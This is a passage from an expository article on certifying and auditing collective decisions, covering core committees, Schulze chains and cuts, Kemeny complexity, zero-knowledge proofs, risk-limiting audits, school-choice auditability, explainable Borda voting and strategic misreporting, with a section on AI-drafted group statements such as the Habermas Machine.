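The fractions act as personal prices. If a voter approves more members of a rival committee than of the elected one, the rival's total weight for that voter is at least φᵥ + 1, because each new member adds 1 and each member who leaves takes away at most 1. The rival therefore costs the voter at least 1. Since each candidate collects strictly less than n/k, the announcer could raise all the prices slightly and obtain Lindahl prices. For {b, d, e}, giving every candidate a weight of 1 is enough. Candidate b then has the largest sum, 1/2 + 4 × 1/3 = 11/6, which is less than 2.

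Goel and colleagues searched for such weights in real participatory budgeting data, including 100 elections with more than 3,000 voters and 50 projects each. On a personal computer, most searches took less than a minute, and the largest took five to ten minutes. They have not proved that their search method always succeeds, but anyone with the ballots can check the weights it finds. They conjecture that suitable weights exist for every election.

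### Fairness is not the same as following a rule

These certificates prove that a committee is fair in a particular sense, whichever method produced it, so they suit an outside auditor. Munagala and colleagues point out that election organizers usually prefer simple methods to complicated ones that guarantee fairness. Berker and colleagues note that local elections in several countries now use newer, proportional rules, but that every known rule sometimes elects a committee outside the core. A certificate can therefore prove that a particular committee is fair in a sense that the rule does not guarantee. Simple methods can do well in practice. On data from Stanford's participatory budgeting platform, Fain and colleagues found that the core outcomes they computed matched those with the highest total utility.

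But as with stable matchings, a proof that an outcome is fair does not show that the organisers followed a specific procedure. In the six-voter example, {a, b, c} and {b, d, e} are both in the core, so a core certificate proves compliance only if the announced rule is to elect any core committee.

Peters and colleagues found one procedure for which payments do prove compliance. In their example, nine voters elect a committee of nine. All the voters approve the same three candidates, and they also form three groups of three, each of which approves three candidates of its own. Stable payments exist for a committee made up of the shared candidates and those of the first two groups. The third group pays for all the shared candidates and has no money left for its own, so its members get three representatives while everyone else gets six.

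To rule this out, Peters and colleagues require everyone who pays for a candidate to pay the same amount, and they count a candidate as representing only those who pay. The nine voters would then prefer to split the cost of a shared candidate equally, at 1/9 of a unit each. Payments can be both equal and stable if the committee contains the three shared candidates and two from each group. Each voter then has five representatives and pays 1/9 for each shared candidate and 1/3 for each of their group's two, for a total of one unit.

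A committee has balanced payments of this kind exactly when a variant of Rule X can return it. Rule X is a known procedure in which voters get equal budgets and buy candidates together. The balanced payments therefore certify that the committee follows this variant, and a computer can check them in polynomial time. As with unbalanced payments, some elections have no such committee of the required size.

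The distinction also matters for blockchains, which need to select validators, the computers that confirm new transactions. Alfonso Cevallos and Alistair Stewart designed a committee rule for this purpose in which somebody computes the result off the chain and the computers running the chain then check it. Those computers all repeat every step that happens on the chain, so leaving the lengthy search to one party means they repeat only the check. If such a check covers only the properties that a rule guarantees, a committee that passes may still differ from the one the rule would have chosen.

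### Does a core committee always exist?

Nobody knows whether every approval election has a core committee. If some do not, the rule "elect a core committee" sometimes selects nothing, as majority rule does when every candidate loses to some other candidate.

Until recently, a general proof existed only for committees of up to three members. Berker et al. and Goel et al. report that Dominik Peters extended the result in 2025 to committees of up to eight members, and to any election with at most 15 candidates. He used proportional approval voting, which gives a committee one point for the first member a voter approves, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on. This method can fail with nine seats.

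Berker and colleagues instead searched for counterexamples without assuming any voting method. Whether a committee is in the core depends only on what share of voters cast each possible ballot, so a result for a fixed number of candidates can cover any number of voters. Their program looks for the shares that are worst for the core. For each committee, it finds the rival whose support exceeds the required share by the most, or falls short by the least. If even the worst election has a committee whose rivals all fall short, a core committee always exists.

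This held for up to seven candidates and every committee size. In the worst elections, the best rival fell short by 1/(k(k + 1)) of the voters. With three seats, for example, four equal groups might each approve a single, different candidate. The group left without a seat has a quarter of the voters but would need a third. The smallest shortfall in these results, 1/42, is far larger than the solver's error tolerance of 0.0001.

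The method quickly becomes slow as the number of candidates and seats grows. The program took up to two and a half hours on a laptop for seven candidates and three seats, but had not finished after 72 hours for eight candidates and four seats. Peters's result covers more candidates, but Berker and colleagues also used the same approach to prove that, for any number of candidates, a core committee exists whenever all but one of them win seats.

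Goel and colleagues limited the number of voters instead, and proved that a core committee exists for up to eight voters with equal weight. They start from a core outcome in which candidates may hold fractions of a seat, then try to round it to whole seats. Suppose a voter's approved candidates hold 2.6 seats in the fractional outcome. If the rounded committee has at least two members this voter approves, any committee they like better must have at least three, which is more than 2.6. So if every voter keeps at least the whole-number part of their fractional total, any group that could object to the rounded committee could also have objected to the fractional outcome, which is impossible because that outcome is in the core.

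Sometimes no rounding of the fractional outcome gives every voter enough representatives. Goel and colleagues then look for a committee that leaves one voter one representative short, and use the prices from the fractional outcome to prove that no group can take advantage of the shortfall. For eight voters, a computer examined about 13.3 million patterns of approval and settled all 1,085,483 cases that earlier steps in the proof had left open.

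Becker and colleagues had already proved the result for seven voters, even when some votes carry more weight than others, so the new case is eight voters with eight different ballots. The proof gives no fast way to find the committee.

### When voters rank whole outcomes

Using approval ballots means assuming that each extra approved member is worth the same. Song and Nguyen let voters rank whole outcomes in any order, as long as any two outcomes can be combined into one that costs no more than the two together and that every voter likes at least as much as either. The core may be empty with such preferences, so they look for outcomes that are close to being in it.

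Song and Nguyen adapt Lindahl equilibrium by making each voter's imaginary income random. Suppose a voter prefers a to b and b to c, the prices of these outcomes are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3, and the voter's income is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The voter buys a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/3. If the price of a rises slightly, the probabilities change only slightly, which restores the gradual response that the existence proof needs. They also relax the requirement that everyone buy the same thing. A voter may buy less of an outcome than the group supplies, but only if the voter's price for it is zero. They prove that an equilibrium of this kind always exists.

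The equilibrium may include fractions of many outcomes, so Song and Nguyen turn it into a lottery. Each draw selects one affordable outcome and a set of voters whom it represents. A represented voter gets something at least as good as anything they could buy with a certain income, so any rival outcome they prefer must cost them more than that income. The prices therefore still limit how many represented voters can object. One version of the lottery represents each voter with probability at least 63 percent, and at most twice as many represented voters prefer any given rival as the exact core would allow. Another version raises the probability to 95 percent, but the limit on objecting voters rises to four times what the exact core would allow.

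They also prove that some single outcome always comes within a factor of 6.24 of the core for all voters. The best general factor had been 32, and no factor below 2 can be guaranteed for every election. The new guarantee is still weak. In the exact core, at most ten out of 100 voters can prefer a rival that uses a tenth of the budget, but a factor of 6.24 allows 62. If a rival uses more than about 16 percent of the budget, every voter could prefer it without violating the guarantee.

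### Slates of AI-written statements

Song and Nguyen's results can also apply to text, because outcomes do not have to be lists of candidates. They cite generative social choice, a framework from 2024 in which a language model writes the statements that a group chooses among. A statement's length can take the place of a project's monetary cost. Suppose 100 residents want a slate of statements about local transport totalling at most 500 words. Each resident is entitled to five words, so ten residents who share a view that the slate ignores can claim a 50-word statement.

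The condition on merging holds if the group keeps every statement when it combines slates, and each resident judges a slate by their favorite statement in it. It may fail if a model condenses two statements into one. For example, a paragraph that both supports and opposes a bypass could please neither side.

People cannot rank every text that a model might write, so in generative social choice a language model answers questions about their preferences on their behalf. Any guarantee about the slate then covers only the preferences that the model reports. If the model is wrong about whether some residents prefer a rival slate, the number who really prefer it can exceed the guaranteed limit by the number of wrong answers. For example, in the exact core, at most ten of the 100 residents could prefer a rival slate of 50 words, but ten wrong answers would raise that limit to 20.

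These errors do less damage if the model only helps find the slate and residents check it, using budget sets of rival slates. A wrong prediction would then show up as a refusal. But residents can only compare the slate with rivals that somebody has written down. Song and Nguyen's efficient algorithm has a similar limit. It guarantees a factor of 11.6 in time that depends on how many rival outcomes the organisers list, but it doesn't protect against a better statement missing from the list.

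## Checking a count from recorded ballots

Once an election office has recorded every ballot, anyone with access to the records can apply the announced rule to them, whether or not the rule is Maskin monotonic. The Borda count, which cannot be certified using budget sets, is one of the easiest rules to check this way because the checker only has to add up points. For more complicated rules, a good proof should take less work to check than a recount, or at least make it easier to see where a count went wrong.

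### Chains and cuts in the Schulze method

The Schulze method picks a winner from the results of all head-to-head contests, even when every candidate loses to some other candidate. The Wikimedia Foundation has used it to elect its board. Suppose 15 voters rank four candidates as follows.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | b, c, a, d |
| 2 | d, b, c, a |
| 5 | d, c, a, b |

Candidate a beats b by 11 votes to 4 (a margin of 7), b beats c by 10 to 5 (a margin of 5), and c beats a by 9 to 6 (a margin of 3). Each of these three beats d by 8 to 7 (a margin of 1).

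A chain is a sequence of candidates, and its strength is the smallest margin of any candidate in it over the next. The chain a, b, c has strength 5, although a loses to c directly. A candidate wins if, for every rival, the strongest chain from the candidate to the rival is at least as strong as the strongest chain back.

To prove that candidate a wins, the office can publish a chain and a cut for each rival. The chain runs from a to the rival, and the cut divides the candidates into two sides, with the rival on one and a on the other. Every chain from the rival back to a must cross the cut, so it cannot be stronger than the largest margin that anyone on the rival's side has over anyone on a's side.

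| Rival | Chain from a | Strength | Rival's side of the cut | Largest margin across the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | a, b | 7 | b, c, d | 3 |
| c | a, b, c | 5 | b, c, d | 3 |
| d | a, d | 1 | d | −1 |

If a is a true winner, a suitable cut exists for every rival. Let k be the strength of the strongest chain from a to the rival. One side of the cut contains the rival and every candidate it can reach by a chain stronger than k. Since a is a winner, the rival has no chain to a stronger than k, so a is on the other side. No candidate on the rival's side has a margin above k over anyone on a's side, because the rival could then reach that person by a chain stronger than k.

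With 15 candidates, the certificate contains 14 chains and 14 cuts. Each cut separates at most 56 pairs of candidates, so checking all the cuts takes at most 784 comparisons once the margins are known.

One counting program, built with the proof-checking software Coq, prints evidence of this kind along with the result. It goes through the ballots one at a time, sets invalid ones aside and records how each valid ballot changes the margins. It then lists a chain and the equivalent of a cut for each comparison a winner has to survive. It also lists similar evidence against each loser. Its developers tested it on up to 100,000 ballots.

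Checking this record takes about as much work as counting the votes, but nobody has to trust the program or the computer that ran it. If two ordinary programs report different winners, nobody can tell from the outputs alone which is wrong. With a certificate, an outsider can find the faulty step, and people who cannot program can check some of the chains and cuts by hand.

The record exposes the ballots. Fifteen candidates allow about 1.3 trillion rankings, so someone buying votes could ask each seller to submit a particular unusual ranking and then look for it in the file. Haines, Pattinson and Tiwari avoid this in *Verifiable homomorphic tallying for the schulze vote counting scheme* by counting encrypted ballots. Homomorphic encryption lets anyone add encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so only the final tally has to become public. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a claim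 without revealing anything else, show that each hidden ballot is valid and that the officials decrypted the tally honestly.

### Why a Kemeny ranking is hard to certify

Kemeny's rule also depends only on head-to-head results, but it selects a complete ranking of the candidates. It chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements, where each disagreement is one voter placing one pair of candidates in the opposite order from the ranking.

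Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021), in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, give an example in which three voters rank four candidates as a > b > c > d, c > a > d > b, and b > c > d > a. The ranking a > b > c > d has six pairwise disagreements with the ballots, and so do two other rankings. In this small case, it is easy to prove that no ranking has fewer. The voters split two to one on five of the six pairs, so every ranking has at least five disagreements. The majorities also put a above b, b above c, and c above a. No ranking can follow all three, and going against one adds a sixth disagreement.

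In larger elections, a simple argument like this may give a lower bound that no ranking reaches. A checker could compare the announced ranking with every other one, but 20 candidates can be ranked in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Proving that a ranking is not optimal is much easier, because one better ranking is enough.

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra explain why a short proof of optimality probably does not exist in general. If every optimal ranking had a proof that was short and quick to check, someone could prove that every ranking has more than k disagreements by publishing an optimal ranking, its proof and its number of disagreements. Deciding the opposite claim, that some ranking has at most k disagreements, is NP-complete, so every problem in coNP would then have short proofs, and NP would equal coNP. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra also prove that recognising an optimal ranking is coNP-complete,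 as Olivier Hudry had conjectured.

In *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, Madarasi (2026) proves that recognising an optimal ranking remains coNP-complete with only three voters, even if they split two to one on every pair. Madarasi also proves that finding the lowest number of disagreements is hard with three voters, which had long been an open question, and notes that Peters independently proved this using a construction found by the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra.

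If more than two thirds of the voters agree on the order of each pair, the majorities form a consistent ranking, which is the only optimal one. If three such majorities formed a cycle, at least one voter would agree with all three, because fewer than a third of the voters would disagree with each. That voter's own ranking would then contain a cycle, which is impossible. A table of head-to-head results is therefore a complete certificate in such an election. Madarasi shows that for any fixed number of voters from three upwards, recognising an optimal ranking is coNP-complete if the guaranteed majority on each pair is two thirds or less.

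### Short proofs of long computations

Cryptography offers a different kind of certificate, which works for any rule that a computer can apply. The office first publishes a commitment to the ballot file, a short fingerprint that hides the ballots. The office can't later substitute a different file, because nobody can feasibly find another one with the same fingerprint. After the count, the office publishes a proof that it knows a file with this fingerprint and that the announced rule, applied to that file, gives the announced winner.

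To build the proof, software translates the count into a long list of small equations. For example, one equation might hold only if a vote is either 0 or 1, and another only if a total equals the previous total plus the next vote. The proof shows that the office knows numbers that satisfy all the equations, without revealing the numbers.

Groth16, a widely used system of this kind that Jens Groth introduced in 2016, produces proofs made of three points on elliptic curves. With a common choice of curve, a proof is 192 bytes however many ballots there are, and checking it usually takes a few milliseconds. The system's security depends on the assumption that certain elliptic curve problems are hard, and on a setup that generates public parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those secrets could forge proofs, so many people usually contribute to the setup, which is secure if at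 least one of them destroys their share of the secrets. Systems that rely only on hash functions do not need such a secret, but their proofs are usually tens or hundreds of kilobytes.

Making the proof takes the most computation. Groth16 requires several elliptic-curve multiplications for each equation. With 100,000 ballots and four candidates, the Schulze method uses 600,000 pairwise comparisons. Even with one equation per comparison, the office would have to perform millions of these multiplications, whereas an ordinary count needs 600,000 additions. Proving that the ballots match the fingerprint adds many more equations. The extra work is manageable for a single election, but it is a serious obstacle for much larger computations, such as training a language model.

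These proofs can also cover Kemeny's rule without contradicting the result about NP and coNP. That result concerns proof systems in which false claims have no proofs. In a system like Groth16, proofs of false claims do exist, but no known method can find one in a realistic amount of time, which is why cryptographers call such proofs "arguments". The office still has to find the optimal ranking and prove that it searched properly. A standard method builds up the best ranking of every possible group of candidates, one candidate at a time. With 20 candidates this takes about ten million steps. With 60 it takes more than 10¹⁹, which is too many for the office to complete.

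### Checking the file against the paper

None of these proofs can reveal that a scanner misread the ballots. Risk-limiting audits address this by checking the announced winner against a random sample of paper ballots. In *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit*, Stark defines an audit with a 5 percent risk limit as one that has at least a 95 percent chance of correcting a wrong result and never changes a right one. The auditors keep sampling until they have strong enough evidence that the announced winner won. If they never do, they count every ballot by hand.

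The audit does not have to check every step of the count. Suppose 100,000 voters elect one of four candidates by instant-runoff voting.

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40,000 | a, b, c, d |
| 35,000 | b, a, c, d |
| 13,000 | c, b, a, d |
| 12,000 | d, a, b, c |

Candidate d drops out first and c second, and a then beats b by 52,000 votes to 48,000. Three assertions are enough to prove that a wins:

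- More ballots rank a first than rank c above a (40,000 to 13,000).
- More ballots rank a first than rank d above a (40,000 to 12,000).
- More ballots rank a above b than b above a (52,000 to 48,000).

While a and c both remain, c can only receive votes from ballots that rank c above a. By the first assertion, fewer ballots do this than rank a first, so a cannot be in last place. By the second assertion, the same holds while d remains. Candidate a therefore stays in the count until c and d have both been eliminated. The only possible opponent left is then b, whom a beats by the third assertion.

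The audit can ignore whether c or d dropped out first, although only 1,000 votes separated them, because a wins either way. Testing three assertions also does not require a stricter test of each one. If a did not win, at least one assertion is false. If the audit has at most a 5 percent chance of accepting that assertion, it has at most a 5 percent chance of confirming the wrong winner.

The number of ballots the auditors must check depends on what the machines recorded. In a card-level comparison audit, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine's record of the same ballots. Misreading one ballot can change the margin between a and b by at most two votes. The reported margin is 4,000, so if a did not beat b, the machines must have misread at least 2,000 ballots, or 2 percent. The margins in the other two assertions are larger, so at least as many ballots would have to be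 wrong for either of those to be false. If any of the three assertions is false, the chance that 149 random draws miss all the errors is therefore at most 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 4.9 percent. If all 149 match, the auditors can confirm the result. In the simplest version, they count everything by hand if any ballot does not match, but practical methods tolerate a few errors and draw a larger sample.

Stark notes that many voting systems cannot link each record to its paper ballot. With such systems, auditors can test the assertions using the paper alone. For the contest between a and b, one method starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 1.04 for every sampled ballot that favours a and by 0.96 for every one that favours b, and stops when the score reaches 20. If a really tied or lost, the expected score never rises above 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. If the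 reported counts are correct, this takes about 3,700 draws on average. The other two assertions take about 40 draws each, and the auditors can use the same sample for all three.

As *The Decisive Power of Indecision* (2024) explains, audits of this kind make sense only if voters have verified a physical record of their votes, usually ballots they marked by hand. Outside observers can then verify the audit as well as the election office can. But if someone has replaced or lost a box of ballots, sampling the remaining ballots will not reveal how those voters voted.

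### What participants can detect

Applicants to schools, bidders in auctions and patients waiting for an organ usually have no file or paper trail to check. They know what they reported and received, but little about anyone else. Grigoryan and Möller (2023), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, cite an investigation into Chicago's elementary schools in 2016–17. Inspectors audited more than 18,200 admissions, and nearly 6,900 failed. Some principals did not know all the rules, others knowingly broke them, and some failures may have been documentation errors. In Boston, a student's tutor, rather than the school authorities, discovered a 2020 error that kept many students from applying to the city's selective exam schools.

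Grigoryan and Möller measure a rule by how many participants would, in the worst case, have to pool their information to detect that the organiser had departed from it. A group detects a deviation if its members' outcomes could not have resulted from the announced rule, whatever everyone else reported. Except for some very restrictive rules, this number is at least two, and it can be as high as the total number of participants.

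Deferred acceptance, the procedure that many school districts use, does as badly as possible. In the earlier example, applicant 1 prefers school X and applicant 2 prefers school Y, while X gives priority to applicant 2 and Y to applicant 1. Suppose there is also an applicant 3, whose first choice is school Z and whom X ranks between the other two. Deferred acceptance gives all three their first choice.

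Suppose the organiser swaps the places of applicants 1 and 2. They tell each other their preferences and find that each wants the other's place, but this does not prove that anything went wrong. If applicant 3 had applied to X first, applicant 3 would have displaced applicant 1 there. Applicant 1 would then have displaced applicant 2 at Y, and applicant 2 would have displaced applicant 3 at X. Everyone would have ended up where the organiser put them. Only applicant 3 can rule this out. With 1,000 applicants, any of the other 998 might have caused the same series of displacements, so applicants 1 and 2 would have to ask them all.

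Under immediate acceptance, a procedure still common in the United States, schools first fill their places with applicants who listed them first. Applicant 1 listed X first and applicant 2 listed it second, so the two of them could prove, without anyone else's information, that X should not have gone to applicant 2. In *Auditability in School Choice* (2024), Grigoryan and Möller report that two applicants' information is also enough under serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in a fixed order. Top trading cycles, like deferred acceptance, can require every applicant's information.

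Auctions show the same contrast. If the winner pays their own bid, they can check the price without anyone's help. If the object went to the wrong person, the winner and a losing bidder who bid more can prove it together. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, an organiser can overcharge with little risk of detection. Suppose the highest bids are 10 and 6, and the organiser charges the winner 8. To prove the overcharge, the winner needs to know that none of the other bidders bid 8.

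The size of the group also determines how many people's private information an auditor or a court has to use to investigate a complaint. It doesn't measure how likely anyone is to complain. In experiments with voting receipts, few voters checked them, and even fewer reported an error when there was one.

Organisers can make checking easier by giving participants more information. In *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, Hakimov and Raghavan distinguish doubts about whether the organiser computed a student's place correctly from doubts about whether it used the promised procedure at all. They show that the first kind can be settled either by published cutoffs or by a "predictable" procedure, which collects students' preferences in a way that lets them learn from their own experience of the process. Settling the second kind requires both. A laboratory experiment strongly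 supported these solutions, and neither cutoffs nor predictable procedures require the organiser to disclose other students' preferences or the schools' priorities.

These findings are compatible with the negative result for deferred acceptance because Hakimov and Raghavan let the organiser communicate with students and ask what a single student can detect, while Grigoryan and Möller ask what a group can deduce from its members' reports and outcomes. Grigoryan and Möller also prove that if priority scores stay private, some deviations from deferred acceptance cannot be detected without everyone's help, even when the whole allocation, everyone's preferences and the cutoffs are published.

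Requiring simple checks can also restrict which rule an organiser can use. Some schools reserve places for disadvantaged groups, and students may want to know whether they received a reserved place or an open one. In *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions*, Hu and Zhang require that every student be able to confirm both their school and their type of place from their own score and the published cutoffs. They also require that nobody receive a place they find unacceptable or gain by misreporting their preferences. Only deferred acceptance with one of two specific rules for how schools choose among applicants meets all these requirements.

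### Proving a count and justifying a result

A voter who accepts that a Borda count was done correctly may still ask why the winner should have won. Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Voting*, point out that a record of the steps in a count lets voters verify it but is unlikely to convince them that the decision is good. They propose explanations that derive the result from principles people find reasonable.

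Three such principles explain why a wins on Ballots 2, where three voters rank the candidates a, c, b and two rank them b, c, a:

1. The rankings a, c, b and b, c, a are exact opposites, so two voters with the first and two with the second cancel out. With only these four votes, all the candidates should tie.
2. The remaining voter ranks a first. With only this vote, a should win.
3. If a candidate is among the winners in each of two groups of voters, the candidates who win in both should win when the groups vote together. Candidate a is the only one who wins in both, so a should win the election.

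Ballots 1 take more work. Three voters rank the candidates a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a, and b wins although a majority ranks a first. Three copies of these ballots have the same head-to-head margins as a combination of 25 votes:

- 15 votes split equally among a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Each candidate has the same position in this cycle, so all three should tie.
- Eight votes split equally between a, b, c and b, a, c, where a and b should tie for first place.
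- One vote for b, a, c and one for b, c, a, where b should win.

Candidate b is the only one among the winners in all three groups, so b should win the combination. The three copies have the same margins as the combination, so adding the exact opposites of the 25 votes cancels out either collection. Both collections must therefore have the same winner. Tripling every vote should not change the result, so b should also win on the original ballots.

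Economists already knew that principles of this kind single out the Borda count, and that every Borda result can be explained from them. Peters and colleagues prove that the number of steps in an explanation grows at most with the square of the number of candidates, and that for almost every set of ballots no explanation can be shorter by more than a constant factor. Their explanation for data from more than 3,000 voters in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, was barely longer than the one for an example with eight voters.

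A derivation like this also proves that the count was correct, provided the ballots are correct. But someone who thinks a majority's first choice should always win could follow every step for Ballots 1 and still reject one of the principles. With the derivation, they can say more specifically what they disagree with than they could with a table of Borda scores.

Peters and colleagues also had automated decisions in mind. In virtual democracy, people give examples of their preferences, and a model learns to predict how each person would rank the options in new cases. The system then applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings. A pilot project used this approach to recommend which organisations should receive food donations. Most such systems use the Borda count, partly because earlier research found that it is robust to prediction errors. An explanation of a result from these systems has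 to cover the predictions as well as the vote.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, an AI system presented in *Science* in 2024, helps a group find a statement on a political question that expresses its members' common ground. It uses both predicted and real votes to choose the statement. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, by Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, describes the process. Members first write down their opinions. A language model then drafts 16 group statements, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the Schulze method selects one. The system repeats this until it has four winning statements. The members rank these four themselves, and the Schulze method picks the final winner.

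The organiser could publish chains and cuts for each of these counts. For the final vote, these would prove that the winner follows from the members' own rankings, but for the earlier votes they would prove only that the winner follows from the predictions.

A single wrong prediction can change the result. Suppose the four candidates in the Schulze example are statements and the 15 ballots are predicted rankings. Statement a wins, and the chains and cuts prove it. The model predicted that two members would rank the statements b, c, a, d, but suppose one of them actually ranks them d, b, c, a. Then eight of the 15 members rank d first, so d should have won. The certificate for a is still valid because it concerns the predicted rankings. Members cannot correct the error in the final vote because they never see d.

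A cryptographic proof could also show that the organiser ran a particular prediction model on the members' written opinions. This would rule out tampering with the predictions, but it would not detect the model's mistakes. Finding those requires asking the members. For example, an auditor could show a random sample of members some pairs of draft statements, ask which they prefer, and compare their answers with the predictions.

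Even with perfect predictions, the Schulze method may be a poor way to find common ground. Chooi and colleagues object that it can override a large minority to please a slight majority. They propose the proportional veto core instead, in which a group's power to block a statement depends on the group's size. For example, 30 percent of the members can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70 percent of the available statements to it.

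In the example with the corrected ranking, the Schulze method selects d, but seven of the 15 members rank d last. These seven are about 47 percent of the members, so they can block any statement if they all prefer more than 53 percent of the alternatives to it. They can block d because they all prefer the other three statements, or 75 percent of the alternatives, to it. Statement c is the only one of the four that no group of members can block, although no member ranks it first.

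Chooi and colleagues give a starker case, in which a language model drafts 99 neutral statements that the members regard as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, the Schulze method selects it, however many neutral ones there are. Under the proportional veto core, even a small minority could block it. The developers of the Habermas Machine found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements in their experiments, but Chooi and colleagues point out that this was true only on average. When they tested voting rules on preferences that ChatGPT had generated for fictional people, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements far from the proportional veto core.

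## What happens when people misreport their preferences

Suppose Ballots 1 are the five voters' true preferences. Three voters rank the candidates a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a, so the Borda count should select b. But if the three who prefer a move b to last place and submit Ballots 2, a wins. Even if only voters 1 and 2 do this, a wins because it still has six points and b drops from seven to five.

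The election office has done nothing wrong, and every check of its count succeeds, even though voters misreported their preferences. The totals are right, and the scanned records match the paper ballots because the voters marked the misreported preferences on the ballots themselves. The certificate proves that the office applied the rule to the reports, but not that the reports were sincere, meaning that they stated people's actual preferences.

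The other two voters can also misreport. If they expect Ballots 2, they can move c to first place, because they prefer c to a.

| | Three voters submit | Two voters submit | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is sincere | a, b, c | b, c, a | 6 | 7 | 2 | b |
| The three misreport | a, c, b | b, c, a | 6 | 4 | 5 | a |
| All five misreport | a, c, b | c, b, a | 6 | 2 | 7 | c |

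In the last row c wins, although all five voters actually prefer b to c. The office could still publish a valid certificate for c.

Keeping the ballots private and asking voters to check a message does not prevent misreporting. The earlier Borda certificate for a requires voters 1 and 2 to confirm that they rank the candidates a, c, b. If Ballots 1 show the voters' true preferences, the other three voters can honestly accept their parts of the message, so a wins if voters 1 and 2 falsely confirm theirs. Borda knew about this problem and intended his rule only for "honest men" (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002, *Implementation Theory*).

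### Refusing a proposal

Budget certificates seem to fit self-interest better, because each person only has to confirm that nothing in their budget set is better for them than the proposal. But Segal points out that a budget protocol does not specify what a person would get by rejecting the message, so we cannot tell from it whether honesty is in that person's interest.

The earlier majority-rule example had one voter with the ranking a, b, c, two with b, a, c and two with c, a, b. Candidate a beats both rivals by three votes to two. Voter 2, who ranks b, a, c, is one of only three who prefer a to c, so every budget certificate for a needs voter 2's confirmation. If voter 2 falsely refuses, nobody can certify a. If the group then falls back on b, voter 2 has gained their favourite candidate by lying. If it falls back on c, voter 2 gets their last choice and would do better to confirm.

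The fallback can also reward false acceptance. Suppose the announcer proposes b and the group will choose c if anyone refuses. Voters 2 and 4 truthfully confirm that they like b at least as much as a, but a third confirmation is needed. Voter 1 prefers a to b, so their confirmation would be false, but they have a reason to give it because they prefer b to c. If they do, the message passes even though a majority prefers a to b.

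### Influencing one's own budget set

A real procedure has to work out the budget sets from what people report, so a person may be able to improve their own budget set by misreporting. In a market, a large trader can improve theirs by moving prices.

In the earlier example, two people trade two goods at equal prices. Suppose the first person scores a bundle by multiplying the cube of the amount of the first good by the amount of the second, so they spend three quarters of their budget on the first good. Suppose the second person has the opposite taste. If both report their preferences truthfully, the first person ends up with 1.5 units of the first good and 0.5 of the second, which they score at 1.69.

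Suppose the first person falsely reports that they would spend only half their budget on the first good. Its price falls to 0.6 times the price of the second good, and the first person gets about 1.33 units of the first good and 0.8 of the second, which they score at 1.90. The second person is worse off, and the result is no longer efficient for the true preferences, because both could gain from further trade. The prices still show that it is efficient for the reported preferences.

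The same lie would backfire in a large market. Among 2,000 traders, half with each taste, it would change the price by only 0.05 percent, so the liar would end up with about one unit of each good, which they score at 1.00. For this reason, Segal treats economies in which every trader is negligibly small as an exception.

His other exception is the Vickrey–Groves–Clarke mechanism, named after three economists and usually abbreviated to VCG. It asks people for their values, chooses the division with the highest total value, and charges each person for the loss that their presence causes to everyone else. Person i's price for division k is

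pᵢ(k) = (the highest total value the others could have without i) − (the others' total value from k).

This formula does not depend on what i reports. Person i's benefit from k, after paying, is the total value of k to everyone minus an amount that i cannot change. An honest report makes the mechanism choose the division that is best for i at these prices, so i cannot gain by lying, whatever the others report.

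In the example with two gloves, the first person values the pair at 3 and a single glove at nothing, and the second values one glove at 2. The first person gets the pair and pays 2, because that is what the second person loses. The first person would still pay 2 if they claimed a higher value, and would lose the pair if they claimed less than 2.

For the second person, the price of a glove is 3, because the first person would lose that much value if the pair were broken up. These two prices give good incentives but don't certify the result. Both people would accept the same result at these prices if the first valued the pair at 2 and the second valued a glove at 3, even though the second should then get a glove. A certificate can use any single price from 2 to 3 for both people, whereas VCG payments depend on their exact values.

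VCG also requires monetary payments, and it assumes that a person's benefit is the value of what they get minus what they pay. Maskin and Sjostrom add that the payments generally do not sum to zero, so the group's members cannot settle them entirely among themselves.

### Nash equilibrium as a budget equilibrium

Economists have found more encouraging results by assuming participants know one another's preferences, although the organiser does not. The organiser designs a game in which everyone sends a message and a fixed formula turns the messages into a decision. The messages are a Nash equilibrium if nobody can get a result they prefer by changing only their own message. The game implements a rule if, for every preference profile, the equilibrium results are exactly the alternatives the rule selects.

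Making honesty an equilibrium does not guarantee honest reports, because lying can be an equilibrium too. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a game in which each person reports everyone's preferences and the organiser ignores a single dissenter. Nobody can gain by departing alone from a unanimous report, even if that report is false.

Every Nash equilibrium is a budget equilibrium. A person's budget set contains every result they could bring about by changing their message while the others keep theirs. The messages are an equilibrium exactly when no one prefers anything in their budget set to the current result. If preferences change but no one starts to prefer another option to that result, the same messages are still an equilibrium, so a rule that the game implements must still select the result. Maskin could therefore prove that only rules with this property, called Maskin monotonicity, can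 be implemented in Nash equilibrium. The Borda count is not Maskin monotonic, so no game can implement it in Nash equilibrium.

Maskin also showed that, with at least three people, a game exists for every Maskin monotonic rule that has "no veto power", meaning it selects any alternative that everyone, or everyone but one person, ranks first. In his game, each person announces an alternative, a complete profile and a whole number from 1 to the number of people.

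1. If everyone announces the same alternative x and the same profile, and the rule selects x at that profile, the result is x.
2. If exactly one person dissents and proposes y, the result is y if, according to the profile the others announced, the dissenter likes x at least as much as y. Otherwise it is x.
3. In all other cases, the numbers pick out one person, whose proposal is the result.

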